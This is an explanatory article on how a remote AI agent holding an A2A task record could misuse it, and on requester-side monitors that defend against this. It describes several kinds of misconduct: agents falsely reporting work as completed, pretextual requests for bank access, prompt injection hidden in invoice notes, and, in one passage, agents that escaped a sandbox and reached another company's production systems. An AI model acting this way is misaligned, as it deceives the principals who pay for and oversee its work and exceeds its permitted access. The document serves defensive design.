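# Task-state manipulation by remote agents and the controls that protect shared task state

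## What a delegated task is and who holds its record

In task delegation between AI agents, one agent hands a piece of work to another and waits for the result. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps. The two agents may belong to different companies, and the work may take seconds or days, so both sides rely on a task record, a stored object that contains the task's identifier, current state, messages and outputs. Usually the agent that does the work also keeps the record. Task-state manipulation is the keeper's misuse of the record, for example to obtain an approval under a pretext or to pass off unfinished work as finished.

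The requester is the agent that delegates a task, and the remote agent is the agent that does the work. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for exchanges between them. In its documents, the requester is the "client" and the remote agent is the "server".

A company's agent might ask a remote accounting agent to reconcile 1,000 supplier invoices by comparing each one with the company's purchase orders, and to pay those that match, up to a total of 50,000 euros. The company is the principal, the party that authorizes the request. It stands to lose money if the accounting agent pays the wrong invoices. It also relies on the reported state of the task to decide matters such as when to release funds and when to close the month's books.

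### A2A's history and use

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's body for agent standards, on 17 August 2026. Ghumare also warns that almost all the field-level detail in the 2025 guides is now wrong. A remote agent must still treat a request without a version header as version 0.3.

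It is harder to establish how widely the protocol is used. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported it, up from about 50 a year earlier, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms had built-in support. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) names some production users, including Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia uses A2A to pass long-running jobs to agents inside apps. Both announcements come from bodies that host the protocol. Outside accounts suggest more limited use. *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026), a developer's blog post from September, finds that usage is still low although many agent frameworks support A2A, and that advanced multi-agent work still mostly happens on a single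 machine. In November, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported that 5 out of 22 AI firms used it.

Supporting a standard takes little effort, so these accounts may differ less than they seem to. None of the figures include tasks that cross from one company to another, where it matters most who holds the record. Commercial software is at least moving to the current version. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) record a switch from 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 in August, with 1.0.0 still in place in November.

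### What the record contains

A requester starts the exchange by sending a message. The remote agent can reply with a message, which ends the exchange, or create a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the version 1.0 data model, lists six fields in a task record. The last column of the table below follows from the rules in the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*.

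| Field | Content | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Unique identifier of the task | The remote agent generates it |
| `contextId` | Identifier that groups related tasks and messages | The remote agent generates it, or accepts one from the requester |
| `status` | Current state, with an optional message and timestamp | The remote agent |
| `artifacts` | Outputs of the task | The remote agent |
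| `history` | Messages from both sides | Both write messages; the remote agent decides which to keep |
| `metadata` | Any custom data | The remote agent stores it |

The task record's only required fields are the identifier and the status. Within the status, only the state is required, and the timestamp is optional. The record has no field for past states, since its history is a list of messages. A requester that wants a history of state changes has to record them as they arrive.

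A message is one turn in the conversation. It has an identifier that its sender creates, a role ("user" for the requester's side, "agent" for the remote agent's) and one or more parts, each of which holds text, raw file bytes, a link to a file or structured data. An artifact has the same kinds of parts but holds what the task produces, such as the reconciliation report or the list of payments. Under the specification, results should be sent as artifacts, and messages are for instructions, questions and progress notes. This matters because a requester that looks for results in the chat may miss them, and messages do not have to be kept.

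The context identifier groups several tasks into one conversation. If the company has more invoices next month, its agent can start a new task in the old context, and the accounting agent can use what it learned about the suppliers. The remote agent must reject a message if its task and context identifiers do not belong together.

A remote agent may answer a request that takes little work with a single message instead of creating a task, which leaves no task record. The requester's code has to treat that message as a complete answer. This is harmless for a question about the weather. But if the accounting agent answered the invoice request with only a message saying that everything was paid, the company would have no task to query or cancel and no artifact to examine.

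### The states

Version 1.0 has eight named task states and a ninth value, "unspecified". Ghumare sorts the eight into active, interrupted and terminal states, as the table does. An active task needs nothing from the requester, an interrupted task is waiting for something from the requester, and a terminal task has ended.

| State | Class | Meaning | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| submitted | active | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The accounting agent has the invoices and has not begun |
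| working | active | The remote agent is processing the task | It is comparing invoices or making payments |
| input-required | interrupted | The remote agent needs more input | Two purchase orders share a number |
| auth-required | interrupted | The remote agent needs authentication or authorisation to go on | It needs access to the company's bank account |
| completed | terminal | The task finished successfully | It has compared all 1,000 invoices and paid the matches |
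| failed | terminal | The task finished with an error | The invoice file is corrupt |
| canceled | terminal | The task stopped before completion | The company withdrew the request |
| rejected | terminal | The remote agent decided not to do the task | It does not handle one of the currencies |
| unspecified | none | The state is unknown or indeterminate | The company has learned nothing |

Ghumare explains that "unspecified" exists because A2A's data format needs a zero value for every list of options. In messages, the state names appear in capitals with a prefix, as in `TASK_STATE_WORKING`.

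A task in a terminal state accepts no further messages. If the company's agent sends another instruction to a completed task, the remote agent must return an error, and follow-up work needs a new task. The requester can ask to cancel a task, and the remote agent will attempt it, but the specification does not guarantee success, since the task may have already finished or passed the point where it can be stopped. A company that notices a mistake halfway through the payments cannot count on a cancel request to halt them.

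The A2A Protocol specification contradicts itself on whether a send call waits for the task, which matters for client code. Its description of the send operation requires an immediate return, but its configuration rules make the call wait by default until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. Ghumare treats waiting as the real behaviour and suspects it as the cause when a team's calls time out at the gateway. Setting the `returnImmediately` option to true avoids the ambiguity, and the company would want an immediate return anyway for 1,000 invoices.

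### How the requester learns of a change

The requester's simplest option is to poll, calling the `GetTask` operation at intervals to read the current record. Polling works with every remote agent and through firewalls that block incoming traffic. However, the requester sees only the state at the time of each poll, so a task that went from working to input-required and back between two polls looks as if it had been working throughout.

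Streaming keeps a connection open so that the remote agent can send each change as it happens. The first event for a task must be the task record, and later events must arrive in the order the remote agent generated them. The stream must close when the task reaches a terminal state. Several streams can follow one task, and each must carry the same events. A requester that loses its connection can subscribe again and receive the current state, but it may have missed status messages while disconnected, so the specification forbids either side from relying on messages to deliver critical information.

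With a webhook, the third channel, the requester registers a web address and the remote agent sends an HTTP request to it whenever the task changes. This suits long jobs because neither side holds a connection open. The requester may receive duplicates, and it must check that the task identifier in each notification is one it expects. The remote agent must attempt each delivery at least once but may give up after repeated failures. If no notification arrives, the task may not have changed, the network may have failed, or the remote agent may have stopped trying, so a careful requester also polls.

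Streaming and webhooks are optional, and a remote agent declares in advance whether it supports them. Polling, streaming and webhooks all deliver updates from the same source, so polling to confirm a webhook notification protects against a lost or forged notification but adds no independent evidence about the work.

### Opaque execution and the custody of the record

A2A's designers assumed that companies would want their agents to cooperate without revealing their inner workings. The specification's term for this is opaque execution. Agents work together using declared capabilities and exchanged information, and neither has to share its plans, memory or tools. A remote agent declares its capabilities in an Agent Card, a published file that lists its name, skills, web addresses and required credentials. The card may carry a cryptographic signature. The listed skills are the provider's own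 description of what the agent is good at.

The company can see that the accounting agent offers invoice reconciliation and that the task's status is "working", but not which invoices the agent has opened, which model it runs or whether it has delegated part of the job. This opacity is a large part of the protocol's appeal, since an accounting firm need not expose its methods or its other clients' data, and the company need not integrate with the firm's internal software. But it also makes the result harder to check. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, put three of their assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. They would choose A2A again, but found that it did not carry enough provenance, meaning information on where an answer came from, for a second person to check the answer.

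The remote agent keeps the task's record. It generates the task identifier, and a requester cannot propose one for a new task. It also sets the task's state and decides which messages stay in the history. It may return fewer of those messages than the requester asked for, and it may purge a finished task, after which a query returns only a "not found" error. The requester contributes its own messages, cancellation requests and webhook addresses, but it learns everything else about the task from the remote agent. The "shared" task state is therefore the remote agent's account, and a reported state can be false even if every message follows the required format.

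The server also holds the task's record in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A connects independent agents (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 moved long-running tasks from the experimental core to an official extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the extension's text, *Tasks*, the server alone decides whether a request becomes a task, and it generates the identifier. A task's status is working, input_required, completed, cancelled or failed. The client polls for the status, sends any answers through a separate update call and can ask for cancellation, which the server must acknowledge but need not carry out. Servers may also push status notifications to clients that subscribe. Teams that use both protocols can misread "completed". In A2A it means that the task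 finished successfully, but in MCP it also covers a tool call that returned an error, because "failed" is only for protocol-level faults.

### What encryption supplies

Four security properties are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes who is at the other end, so the company and the accounting firm each know they are talking to the other. Authorisation determines what that party may do, such as read this task, cancel it or spend up to 50,000 euros. Integrity in transit means that nobody altered a message between sender and receiver. Truth of content means that the message matches what happened, so if the accounting agent reports 1,000 comparisons, it has made 1,000.

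In production, A2A requires HTTPS or, for one of its transports, plain TLS, the encryption layer that HTTPS uses. TLS protects the integrity of traffic in transit and keeps outsiders from reading it. It also provides part of authentication. When the requester connects, the remote agent's server presents a certificate, which the requester can check to confirm that it has reached the intended domain. The A2A Protocol specification recommends this check but does not require it. TLS normally does not authenticate the requester unless both sides use certificates, so the requester attaches credentials, such as an access token, to every request, and the remote agent must verify them each time.

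With webhooks, the remote agent opens the connection instead of the company, so the certificate identifies the company's server and the company needs another way to recognise the caller. The company can supply a secret when it registers the webhook address, and the remote agent must then include that secret in each notification. The secret is optional, and a company that doesn't set one accepts notifications from anyone who learns the address and a valid task identifier.

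The remote agent decides by its own policies what an authenticated requester may do. The protocol leaves that logic to each implementation, and encryption plays no part in it. Eon's engineers ran into a related limit when they found that A2A carried the identity of the software that passed on a question, but not of the person who asked it. Encryption also doesn't ensure that a report is true. If the accounting agent reports "completed" after skipping half the invoices, TLS still delivers that report intact and from the right sender.

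### An honest run of the invoice task

Suppose that the accounting agent is competent and honest. The figures are invented.

1. The company's agent reads the Agent Card, finds the reconciliation skill and obtains credentials through a separate channel. No task exists yet.
2. It sends a message with the 1,000 invoices, the purchase orders, the instruction to pay matches and the limit of 50,000 euros. It also registers a webhook and asks for an immediate return. The accounting agent creates a task, generates the task and context identifiers and returns the record with the state **submitted**.
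3. The accounting agent starts comparing and changes the state to **working**. A progress message puts the count at 400 invoices.
4. Twelve invoices cite a purchase order number that the company used twice. The accounting agent changes the state to **input-required** and asks which order applies. The company's agent replies with a message that carries the same task identifier, and the state returns to **working**.
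5. The comparison ends with 930 matches worth 46,200 euros. To pay them the accounting agent needs an access token for the company's bank, so it changes the state to **auth-required**. The company's finance officer compares the total with the limit and grants access on the bank's own site. The state returns to **working**.
6. The accounting agent makes the 930 payments. It attaches two artifacts, a report on all 1,000 invoices with a reason for each of the 70 mismatches and a list of the payments, and changes the state to **completed**.
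7. The webhook notification reaches the company's agent, which calls `GetTask` and downloads the final record with both artifacts.

During the run, the company's agent received seven state reports, a few messages and two files, but it observed none of the comparisons. An accounting agent that compared only 200 invoices and guessed the rest could have sent the same reports in the same order. The accounting agent wrote every account of the payments except the bank's statement.

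## Listing the ways a remote agent could misuse the record

Before sending the first invoice, the company should work out which false entries would hurt it, because the accounting agent writes almost everything the company knows about the task. A threat list does this for one delegation by identifying who might put something false or harmful into the record, what each party would gain, and how the requester would notice.

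### Who might misuse the record

The list needs four kinds of adversary, because a control that stops one can be useless against another.

A malicious operator is a firm that cheats on purpose. It controls the agent, the server, the logs and the record, so a check that runs on the operator's machines cannot protect the company.

A compromised agent belongs to an honest firm, but an outsider steers it. The outsider usually does this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document so that the model follows them. For example, a supplier could put such instructions in the notes field of an invoice. The firm's own logs still have some value in this case, and the firm has good reason to help.

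A careless agent can wrongly report success without anyone intending it. Published attack models can leave this case out. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) assume that every agent except the attacker is honest and follows the protocol. Their control runs, which had no attacker, suggest that the careless agent still belongs on the list. They gave teams of four agents puzzles and split the clues among the members. Each agent did what it could and passed on the rest, until one judged that nothing was left to do and returned a final answer. Teams running gpt-6.1-sol were right in 91 of 100 runs. Teams running a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, were right in 38 and tended to return an answer too early. A requester would have taken each wrong answer for a finished task.

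Some agents fall between careless and malicious because they pursue a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which agents told to solve a security benchmark escaped their sandbox through an unknown software flaw. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help.

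An intermediary sits between the company and the agent that does the work. If the accounting agent passes the foreign-currency invoices to a second firm's agent, it relays that agent's states to the company and the company's answers back, and it can alter both. It can also shift the blame to another agent. In one attack that Laws and colleagues tested, the attacker got an honest agent to return the wrong answer. This worked in 86% of runs with gpt-6.1-sol and 91% with Qwen, counting only runs that the attacker took part in and that the team got right without it.

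### What a wrong report is worth in each state

The next step is to take the task states one by one, suppose the report is wrong, and ask who benefits. For the invoice task, the answers might look like this.

| Reported state | What may have happened | What the remote agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | It has read the invoices and started nothing | It keeps the job and the company's price data at no effort |
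| working | It has stopped, or has already made the payments | Time before anyone examines the result |
| input-required | It has all it needs | Information it has no use for in this task, such as other suppliers' prices |
| auth-required | The comparison is unfinished | Early or wider access to the bank account |
| completed | It compared 200 of the 1,000 invoices | Its fee, and an end to the company's attention |
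| failed | It has made some or all of the payments | The company runs the task again and pays an accomplice twice |
| canceled | It continued to pay after the cancel request | The company stops watching |
| rejected | It has kept a copy of the invoices | The data, with no duty to deliver anything |

A remote agent can gain time by misreporting a task as active, get the requester to hand something over by misreporting it as interrupted, and end the requester's scrutiny by misreporting it as terminal. The company should therefore check a task most carefully just before it stops monitoring it.

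Several of these cases can happen without malice. An accounting agent could lose its connection just after the bank accepts a payment and report "failed" in good faith. The company would face the same risk of paying twice. Even resending a request carries some of this risk, because the A2A Protocol specification allows, but does not require, a remote agent to detect duplicates using message identifiers.

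### Five classes of misuse

Sorting the cases by the kind of check that could catch them gives five classes.

1. An illegal transition is a state change that the protocol forbids. The accounting agent reports "completed", then moves the same task back to "working" and asks for a second bank token. A2A's guide *life of a task* rules this out: a task in a terminal state cannot restart.
2. A false report is a permitted change that does not match what happened. The agent reports "completed" with 800 invoices unread, "failed" after the bank has paid, or "working" for weeks on end.
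3. An interruption can serve as a pretext. The agent asks the finance officer to approve a payment run before it has finished comparing the invoices.
4. Equivocation means giving different accounts of the same task to different parties or over different channels, and later edits have much the same effect. The agent tells the company that it made 930 payments and tells the company's auditor 900, or it replaces the reconciliation report after the finance officer has approved it.
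5. In a third-party write, someone other than the requester and the remote agent changes the task. Another client of the accounting firm sends a message into the company's conversation that marks an unmatched invoice as approved.

A state-machine check compares each reported state with the one before it and accepts only the changes on a fixed list.

| Class | Gain to the attacker | What the requester sees | Can a state-machine check catch it? |
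|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal transition | Another chance to obtain data or access on a closed task | A closed task that is active again | Yes, if the requester kept the earlier state |
| False report | Pay for undone work, delay or a duplicate payment | A normal run | No |
| Interruption as a pretext | Information, credentials or an approval | An ordinary question | No, because the pause is legal |
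| Equivocation or later edit | Parties act on different facts, or evidence disappears | One consistent account, unless it compares copies | Only if the accounts differ in the state and the requester holds both |
| Third-party write | Influence over someone else's task | A message it did not send, or nothing | No, because the resulting changes are usually legal |

The check has a firm "yes" in only one row, and a deliberate attacker can easily avoid the behavior that row describes. For example, an agent that wants a second bank token can ask for it before it reports "completed". The check is still worth having, mainly because it catches faulty and careless agents, but it works only on changes the requester sees, and polling can miss some.

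Deleting a record belongs in the same category as editing it later. The A2A specification advises servers not to distinguish between a task that does not exist and one that the caller is not allowed to see. This avoids revealing tasks to callers without access, but it also means the company can learn little from a "not found" error about why a record has gone.

### Why false reports are the hardest to catch

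A protocol's rules govern the order of task-state labels but don't ensure that a label is accurate. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "completed" without specifying a test of success or who should apply one.

A little notation shows that better transition rules cannot fix this. Let $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ be the states that the company receives, and let $T$ be the set of permitted changes. The check accepts the run if

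$$(r_i, r_{i+1}) \in T \quad \text{for every } i < n.$$

Let $w$ stand for what the accounting agent did. The report $r$ is true if it matches $w$, but the check does not use $w$. An agent that compares only 200 invoices can send the same $r$ as an honest one, so any test that uses only $r$ must accept both or reject both. Signatures on the reports do not help, since the dishonest agent signs its false statements with its own valid key.

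Artifacts make lying harder, but the argument still holds. To fake a report on 800 invoices it hasn't read, the accounting agent has to produce entries that match invoices the company also holds, and a spot check could expose the fake. The check works because the company did not get its copy of the invoices from the agent, and the bank statement is useful for the same reason.

While an agent reports "working", the company can never tell whether it has stalled or is just slow, whereas a false "completed" is wrong from the moment the agent sends it. The company can only set a deadline and treat a missed one as a failure, whatever the cause.

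Experiments by Laws and colleagues show what an attacker can do in a setting that does not use A2A but has the same difficulty. When the attacker returned a wrong answer, it succeeded in every run in which it got a turn and the team would otherwise have been right. With gpt-6.1-sol, these runs took 0.4 times as long as honest ones and used 0.3 to 0.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In another attack, the attacker kept sending the task to an honest agent with instructions to send it back. This multiplied the number of handovers by about 12 and the running time by 2.4. The final answer was still correct 82% of the time, against 91% without an attacker, so from outside the team would have looked slow.

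In their defence, each agent signs its message and includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the previous message. This caught every attempt to rewrite the task or tamper with the list of earlier work, but it could only narrow the blame to two agents. A plainly wrong answer passed all the cryptographic checks, so the researchers also had a language model audit the record. The model identified the right agent in every run where the attacker itself returned a wrong answer, and in 83% of runs where the attacker had corrupted an intermediate result.

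These figures overstate how well the auditor detects lies. The researchers told it that an attack had taken place and asked who was responsible. They scored it only on runs that contained an attack, so the scores don't measure how often it would accuse an honest team. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. On a subset of seven attacks, the auditor averaged 96% with the researchers' own prompt and 64% with one adapted from research on accidental failures. The auditor could also read each agent's assigned work and results step by step. A company that delegates over A2A usually can't see the accounting firm's work in that detail, so it should expect worse results.

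### Two published threat analyses of A2A

A builder can start from *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which applied a threat-modelling method called MAESTRO to A2A in April 2025, the month the protocol launched. MAESTRO extends older methods to AI agents by dividing a system into seven layers and looking for threats within and between them. The layers are the underlying models, data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents.

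The analysis lists ten threats. The most relevant here is the seventh, in which a privileged user or agent manipulates state transitions, or turns off logging on the server, to conceal unauthorised actions. To counter this, the analysis proposes role-based access control, logs with integrity checks, separation of duties, security audits and multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts. These are all sensible, but the server's operator has to apply them, so they help an honest accounting firm catch a dishonest employee or a compromised agent but don't protect a company whose accounting firm is itself dishonest.

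The list is also out of date. It describes six states and omits "rejected" and "auth-required", the state in which a remote agent asks for access to the bank. It still has the client choose the task identifier, which the remote agent now generates.

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, September 2026) is the second analysis, and is newer and more systematic. It examines the text of the version 1.0 specification for weaknesses that a fully compliant party could use against others. Such a party meets every requirement marked MUST, follows every recommendation marked SHOULD, and switches on every optional safeguard, such as signatures on Agent Cards, so the weaknesses found are in the specification rather than in careless implementations.

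The method has three stages, with language models doing much of the work and people checking between stages.

1. Two separate passes turn the specification into formal statements, one reading for definitions and the other for rules. After merging and checking against the source, 929 statements remain.
2. The 283 statements that describe states or changes go into a finite-state machine, a map of all the situations an interaction can be in and the steps between them. The first draft has 38 states and 245 transitions, and the removal of duplicates leaves 37 and 76. These states cover the whole interaction from discovery to termination, so there are many more than A2A's eight task states.
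3. A model searches the map for possible attacks. A candidate survives only if every step exists in the map, compliant parties could carry it out, no rule of any strength prevents it, and the missing protection is absent from the whole specification.

Five rounds of searching produced 17 distinct candidates, of which 16 passed automated verification. The first three authors then reviewed those 16 by hand and kept 11, discarding one duplicate and four attacks that existing rules already prevent. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of the 15 reported findings were real, a precision of 73.3%.

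The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which needs more care. F1 combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of real weaknesses that the method finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With $P = 11/15$, an F1 of 84.6% requires $R = 1$, meaning that the method missed nothing. This can hold only relative to the method's own candidates, because there is no independent list of A2A's weaknesses to compare them with. The precision is more informative, but it depends heavily on the judgement of three people who built the tool, who rejected a quarter of what the automated step had accepted.

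On a benchmark of 14 other protocols with known state machines, the method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even with a language model judging whether differently worded labels meant the same thing. If the A2A map has similar gaps, there may be attacks that the search could not have found.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification and asked it directly for attacks. Two of these zero-shot runs produced nine candidates, and all nine failed verification, mostly because they broke rules the model had overlooked. The full method used the same model for its search, so the comparison suggests that the map helps. However, it covers only two zero-shot runs and five runs of the full method, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6. A full pass of the method cost about $41 in model fees, cheap enough to repeat whenever the specification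 changes.

The eleven weaknesses range from unverified claims of skill to one client's ability to enter another's conversation. Two arise in discovery, one when a task starts, four while it runs and four during interruptions. None belongs to termination, the stage in which an agent reports "completed" or "failed", because the method is to look for missing rules and an agent can lie about finished work even when no rule is missing. The paper does mention fabricated results, but as a consequence of false skill claims. A builder who used the eleven findings as a threat list would have good material on pretexts and third-party writes but very little on false reports.

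### Whether the omissions are protocol flaws

Lotfi and colleagues call their findings vulnerabilities of the protocol. Others would call many of them decisions to leave a matter to implementers.

The critics' strongest argument starts from the assumption that every party follows the whole specification, including the optional parts. If one party can still harm another, a company cannot protect itself by requiring compliance in a contract. Some protections also need a common format. When a request passes through three firms, the last can verify who made it only if all three attach the requester's identity in a form the others can read, which no single firm can ensure.

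There is also some evidence that controls left to others do not get built. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined who owns and who enforces the security controls in several agent protocols. It found 32 gaps across four of them, including A2A and MCP. In 18 of these gaps, the specification assigned the responsibility, but the software development kit (the library that programmers build on) had no mechanism to enforce it. The study used version 0.3.25 of the A2A kit, which predates 1.0, so the count may have changed.

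The defence is that a general standard should not settle such questions. A2A carries both weather queries and bank payments, and a single rule on how long an approval lasts would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. AGNTCY calls the boundary deliberate and can cite the released specification, which describes authorisation logic as "implementation-specific" and states that the protocol does not prescribe authorisation boundaries. A newer working draft adds that A2A does not define the scope, validity or revocation of an approval, and leaves these to the agent's implementation, the credential issuer or an extension. Banks could therefore agree on an extension for payments without imposing it on everyone else.

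AGNTCY acknowledges that A2A has no standard way to tie a credential to a particular task, and that parts of a complete approval flow are still missing. It also promotes an identity service that fills part of this gap, so it has an interest in the gap being real.

The disagreement is partly about how to classify protections that the specification omits. Lotfi and colleagues' method excludes omissions that are intentional design choices, but vaguely leaving a protection to implementers does not qualify as one. Under that rule, the working draft's more explicit wording could turn a vulnerability into a design choice without reducing what an attacker can do. Zheng and colleagues instead count a failure as a breach of the standard only if it violates a MUST, and they class A2A's failures on delegation, consent, audit records and credentials as "hardening gaps", protections that the specification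 never required.

It is more useful for someone building a delegation to ask whether the requester can close the gap alone. Lotfi and colleagues count A2A's lack of a time limit on interrupted states as a weakness, but the company can set its own limit in an afternoon. It cannot create a chain of verified identities across three firms by itself. The critics' case is strong for gaps like the missing identity chain and fairly weak for gaps like the missing time limit. The dispute hardly matters for false reports, because a rule requiring agents to tell the truth would not give the company a way to check whether they had.

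### Demonstrations and incidents

The evidence for these threats comes almost entirely from analysis and demonstration. Habler and colleagues reasoned from the design of the protocol and rated likelihood in words such as "high", without giving frequencies. Lotfi and colleagues worked from the specification and report no real-world incidents. Laws and colleagues attacked a laboratory system. Zheng and colleagues ran some of their attacks against real software kits, but they warn against using the results to estimate how common such failures are.

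None of the real-world cases that these works mention involves a false task state. Zheng and colleagues cite security flaws in MCP servers that let an attacker run commands or read files. The OpenAI evaluation was a test, though it did reach another company's live systems. These cases don't show how often remote agents misreport their work. Counts of reported incidents would probably be too low anyway, because a company that accepts a false "completed" without checking it won't know there is anything to report.

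The company can rank its list by how much each entry could cost, even without knowing how often each one happens. A false "failed" status after the payments have gone out could lead it to pay the same 46,200 euros again, because a second task would come with a new limit of 50,000. A "completed" status that hides 800 unread invoices might cost as much if the agent guessed which ones to pay. A task stuck in "working" delays the month's accounts. A needless question about supplier prices may cost nothing unless the accounting firm also works for a competitor.

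## Checking each reported change before acting on it

A requester's first defence is a monitor, a program on its own side that checks every report against a state machine before any other software acts on it. The monitor needs a local copy of the last state it accepted, a table of permitted changes, a way to detect forged or repeated reports, and a mapping from the remote agent's states to the company's own.

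### The transition table

Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol specification defines each task state in a sentence or two, and its rules on state changes are scattered across other sections. It has no transition table, so an implementer has to assemble one from those rules.

Eight states allow 56 changes from one state to another. The monitor rejects the 28 that start in a terminal state. The specification's text or examples describe 14 of the other 28, though the count takes some judgement. The implementer must decide how to handle the remaining 14, and the last two columns show a cautious choice for the invoice task. To "question" a change means to read the record again and, if it still shows the change, to ask a person to look at it.

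| Last accepted state | Specification describes a change to | Silent: accept | Silent: question |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (first report) | any of the eight states | – | – |
| submitted | working, canceled, rejected | input-required, auth-required, failed | completed |
| working | input-required, auth-required, completed, failed, canceled, rejected | – | submitted |
| input-required | canceled, rejected | working, auth-required, failed | submitted, completed |
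| auth-required | working, canceled, rejected | input-required, failed | submitted, completed |
| completed, failed, canceled or rejected | nothing: refuse every change | – | – |

The first reported state can be any state, because a send call that waits for the task returns only when the task has ended or paused. The guide *life of a task* gives an example where the first reply is already "completed". The check flags changes that look odd for a task involving 1,000 invoices: finishing without reporting any work, finishing without the answer the agent was waiting for, or going back to "submitted" after starting.

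The specification does not define even the most ordinary change in the table, from input-required back to working. It instructs the client to send another message but does not name the state that follows. Libraries have filled such gaps differently. In a2akit's *Task Lifecycle*, a task returns to submitted after the client answers. In *Task lifecycle* from Corti, a healthcare AI company, it returns to working, and a task can also go straight from submitted to auth-required.

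The code of ADK-Rust's *adk-server 1.0.0* includes a full table of allowed state changes and attributes it to section 5.5 of the specification, but that section covers the spelling of JSON field names. The table forbids a change from working to rejected, which the specification allows. A company that copied this table into its monitor would get a false alarm whenever an honest agent rejected a task it had already started.

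A protocol can itself require checks on changes to a task's status. Under BIAN's *Transition task status*, part of a governance protocol for agents in banking, each request to change a task's status must refer to the artifact that authorises the change, and the server rejects invalid changes with an error. A2A has nothing comparable, so a requester and a remote agent can both follow its specification and still disagree about a change.

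### Allowing for missed reports

The table describes single steps, but a requester often sees only some of them, whether it polls or receives webhook notifications. The specification's webhook example shows a submitted task and then a notification that it is completed, with no update in between.

Let $T$ be the set of changes that the table describes or accepts, and let $T^{+}$ contain every pair of states that a chain of changes in $T$ connects. If the last accepted state is $s$ and the new one is $t$, the monitor should require

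$$(s,t) \in T \ \text{ on an unbroken stream}, \qquad (s,t) \in T^{+} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The second test is much weaker. A task in any active or interrupted state can reach every other state except submitted through some chain of legal changes. The test therefore rejects 31 of the 56 changes: the 28 exits from terminal states and three returns to submitted. If the accounting agent runs on a2akit, those returns are also legal, and the test rejects only the 28 exits.

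A company that polls should therefore care more about keeping track of terminal states than about the details of its table. The Rust library in a2a_ao's *task.rs* enforces only the rule that a task cannot leave a terminal state, which is nearly all that a polling requester can enforce. The rule also guards against ordinary faults. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Beta1 Released* lists a fix that made finished tasks correctly reject further operations, so earlier pre-release versions of that library did not.

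### From a report to a local state

The monitor puts every report through the same steps.

1. **Match the identifiers.** It looks up the task and context identifiers among the tasks that the company started, and drops the report if either is unknown or the two do not belong together. This comes first because the secret that a webhook call must carry depends on the task.
2. **Authenticate the source.** For a poll or a stream, it checks the server's certificate. For a webhook call, it checks the secret.
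3. **Discard duplicates.** It computes a fingerprint of the report's contents and stops if the fingerprint equals that of the last accepted report.
4. **Check the order.** Within one stream, it relies on the order of arrival. A webhook call only prompts it to call `GetTask`, and it runs one poll at a time so that an old answer cannot overtake a newer one.
5. **Test the transition** against $T$ or $T^{+}$.
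6. **Refuse any exit from a terminal state,** however many reports it may have missed. It keeps the old state, saves both versions of the record and alerts a person.
7. **Map the remote state to a local one.** It saves the new state, the fingerprint, the time of receipt and any follow-up action in a single database transaction, so that a crash cannot leave the action done but unrecorded.

Datalite's *A2A Agent Task* documents a monitor of this kind for a platform that runs business processes and hands some steps to remote agents. It polls after 2, 5 and 10 seconds and then every 30 seconds. Its fingerprint covers the task identifier, state, timestamp, status message and artifacts. A new progress message therefore counts as an update even if the state is still "working". A repeat of the same report does not trigger the same action again.

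Datalite's rule can discard a real change because it compares a new fingerprint with every one it has accepted before. Suppose the accounting agent sends no timestamps or status messages, and its task goes from working to input-required and back. The second "working" report then has the same fingerprint as the first, so the monitor would discard it and continue to treat the agent as waiting for an answer. Comparing only with the last accepted report avoids this, but an old report that arrives late can then look new. This is why step 4 reads the current record before changing anything.

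### What each remote state should set off

The company's own software should act on local states, and their names should make clear that they rest on someone else's word.

| Remote state | Local state | What the company's software may do |
|---|---|---|
| submitted | acknowledged | Start the clock |
| working | in progress | Show progress |
| input-required | question pending | Pass the question to staff |
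| auth-required | access request pending | Pass the request to the finance officer |
| completed | reported complete | Save the artifacts, withdraw bank access, begin checks |
| failed | reported failed | Withdraw bank access and look for payments before any retry |
| canceled | reported canceled | The same |
| rejected | reported rejected | The same, then look for another provider |
| unspecified or unknown | unchanged | Poll again, then ask a person |

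A remote "completed" must not trigger anything the company cannot undo, such as paying the accounting firm's fee, closing the month's books or deleting its own copies of the invoices. The monitor has confirmed only that the report came from the right server and that "completed" may follow the previous state. The company still has to judge whether the work is done, and it can keep the task in the local state "reported complete" while it does so. It can safely withdraw bank access in the meantime, because an agent that has not finished can ask for it again.

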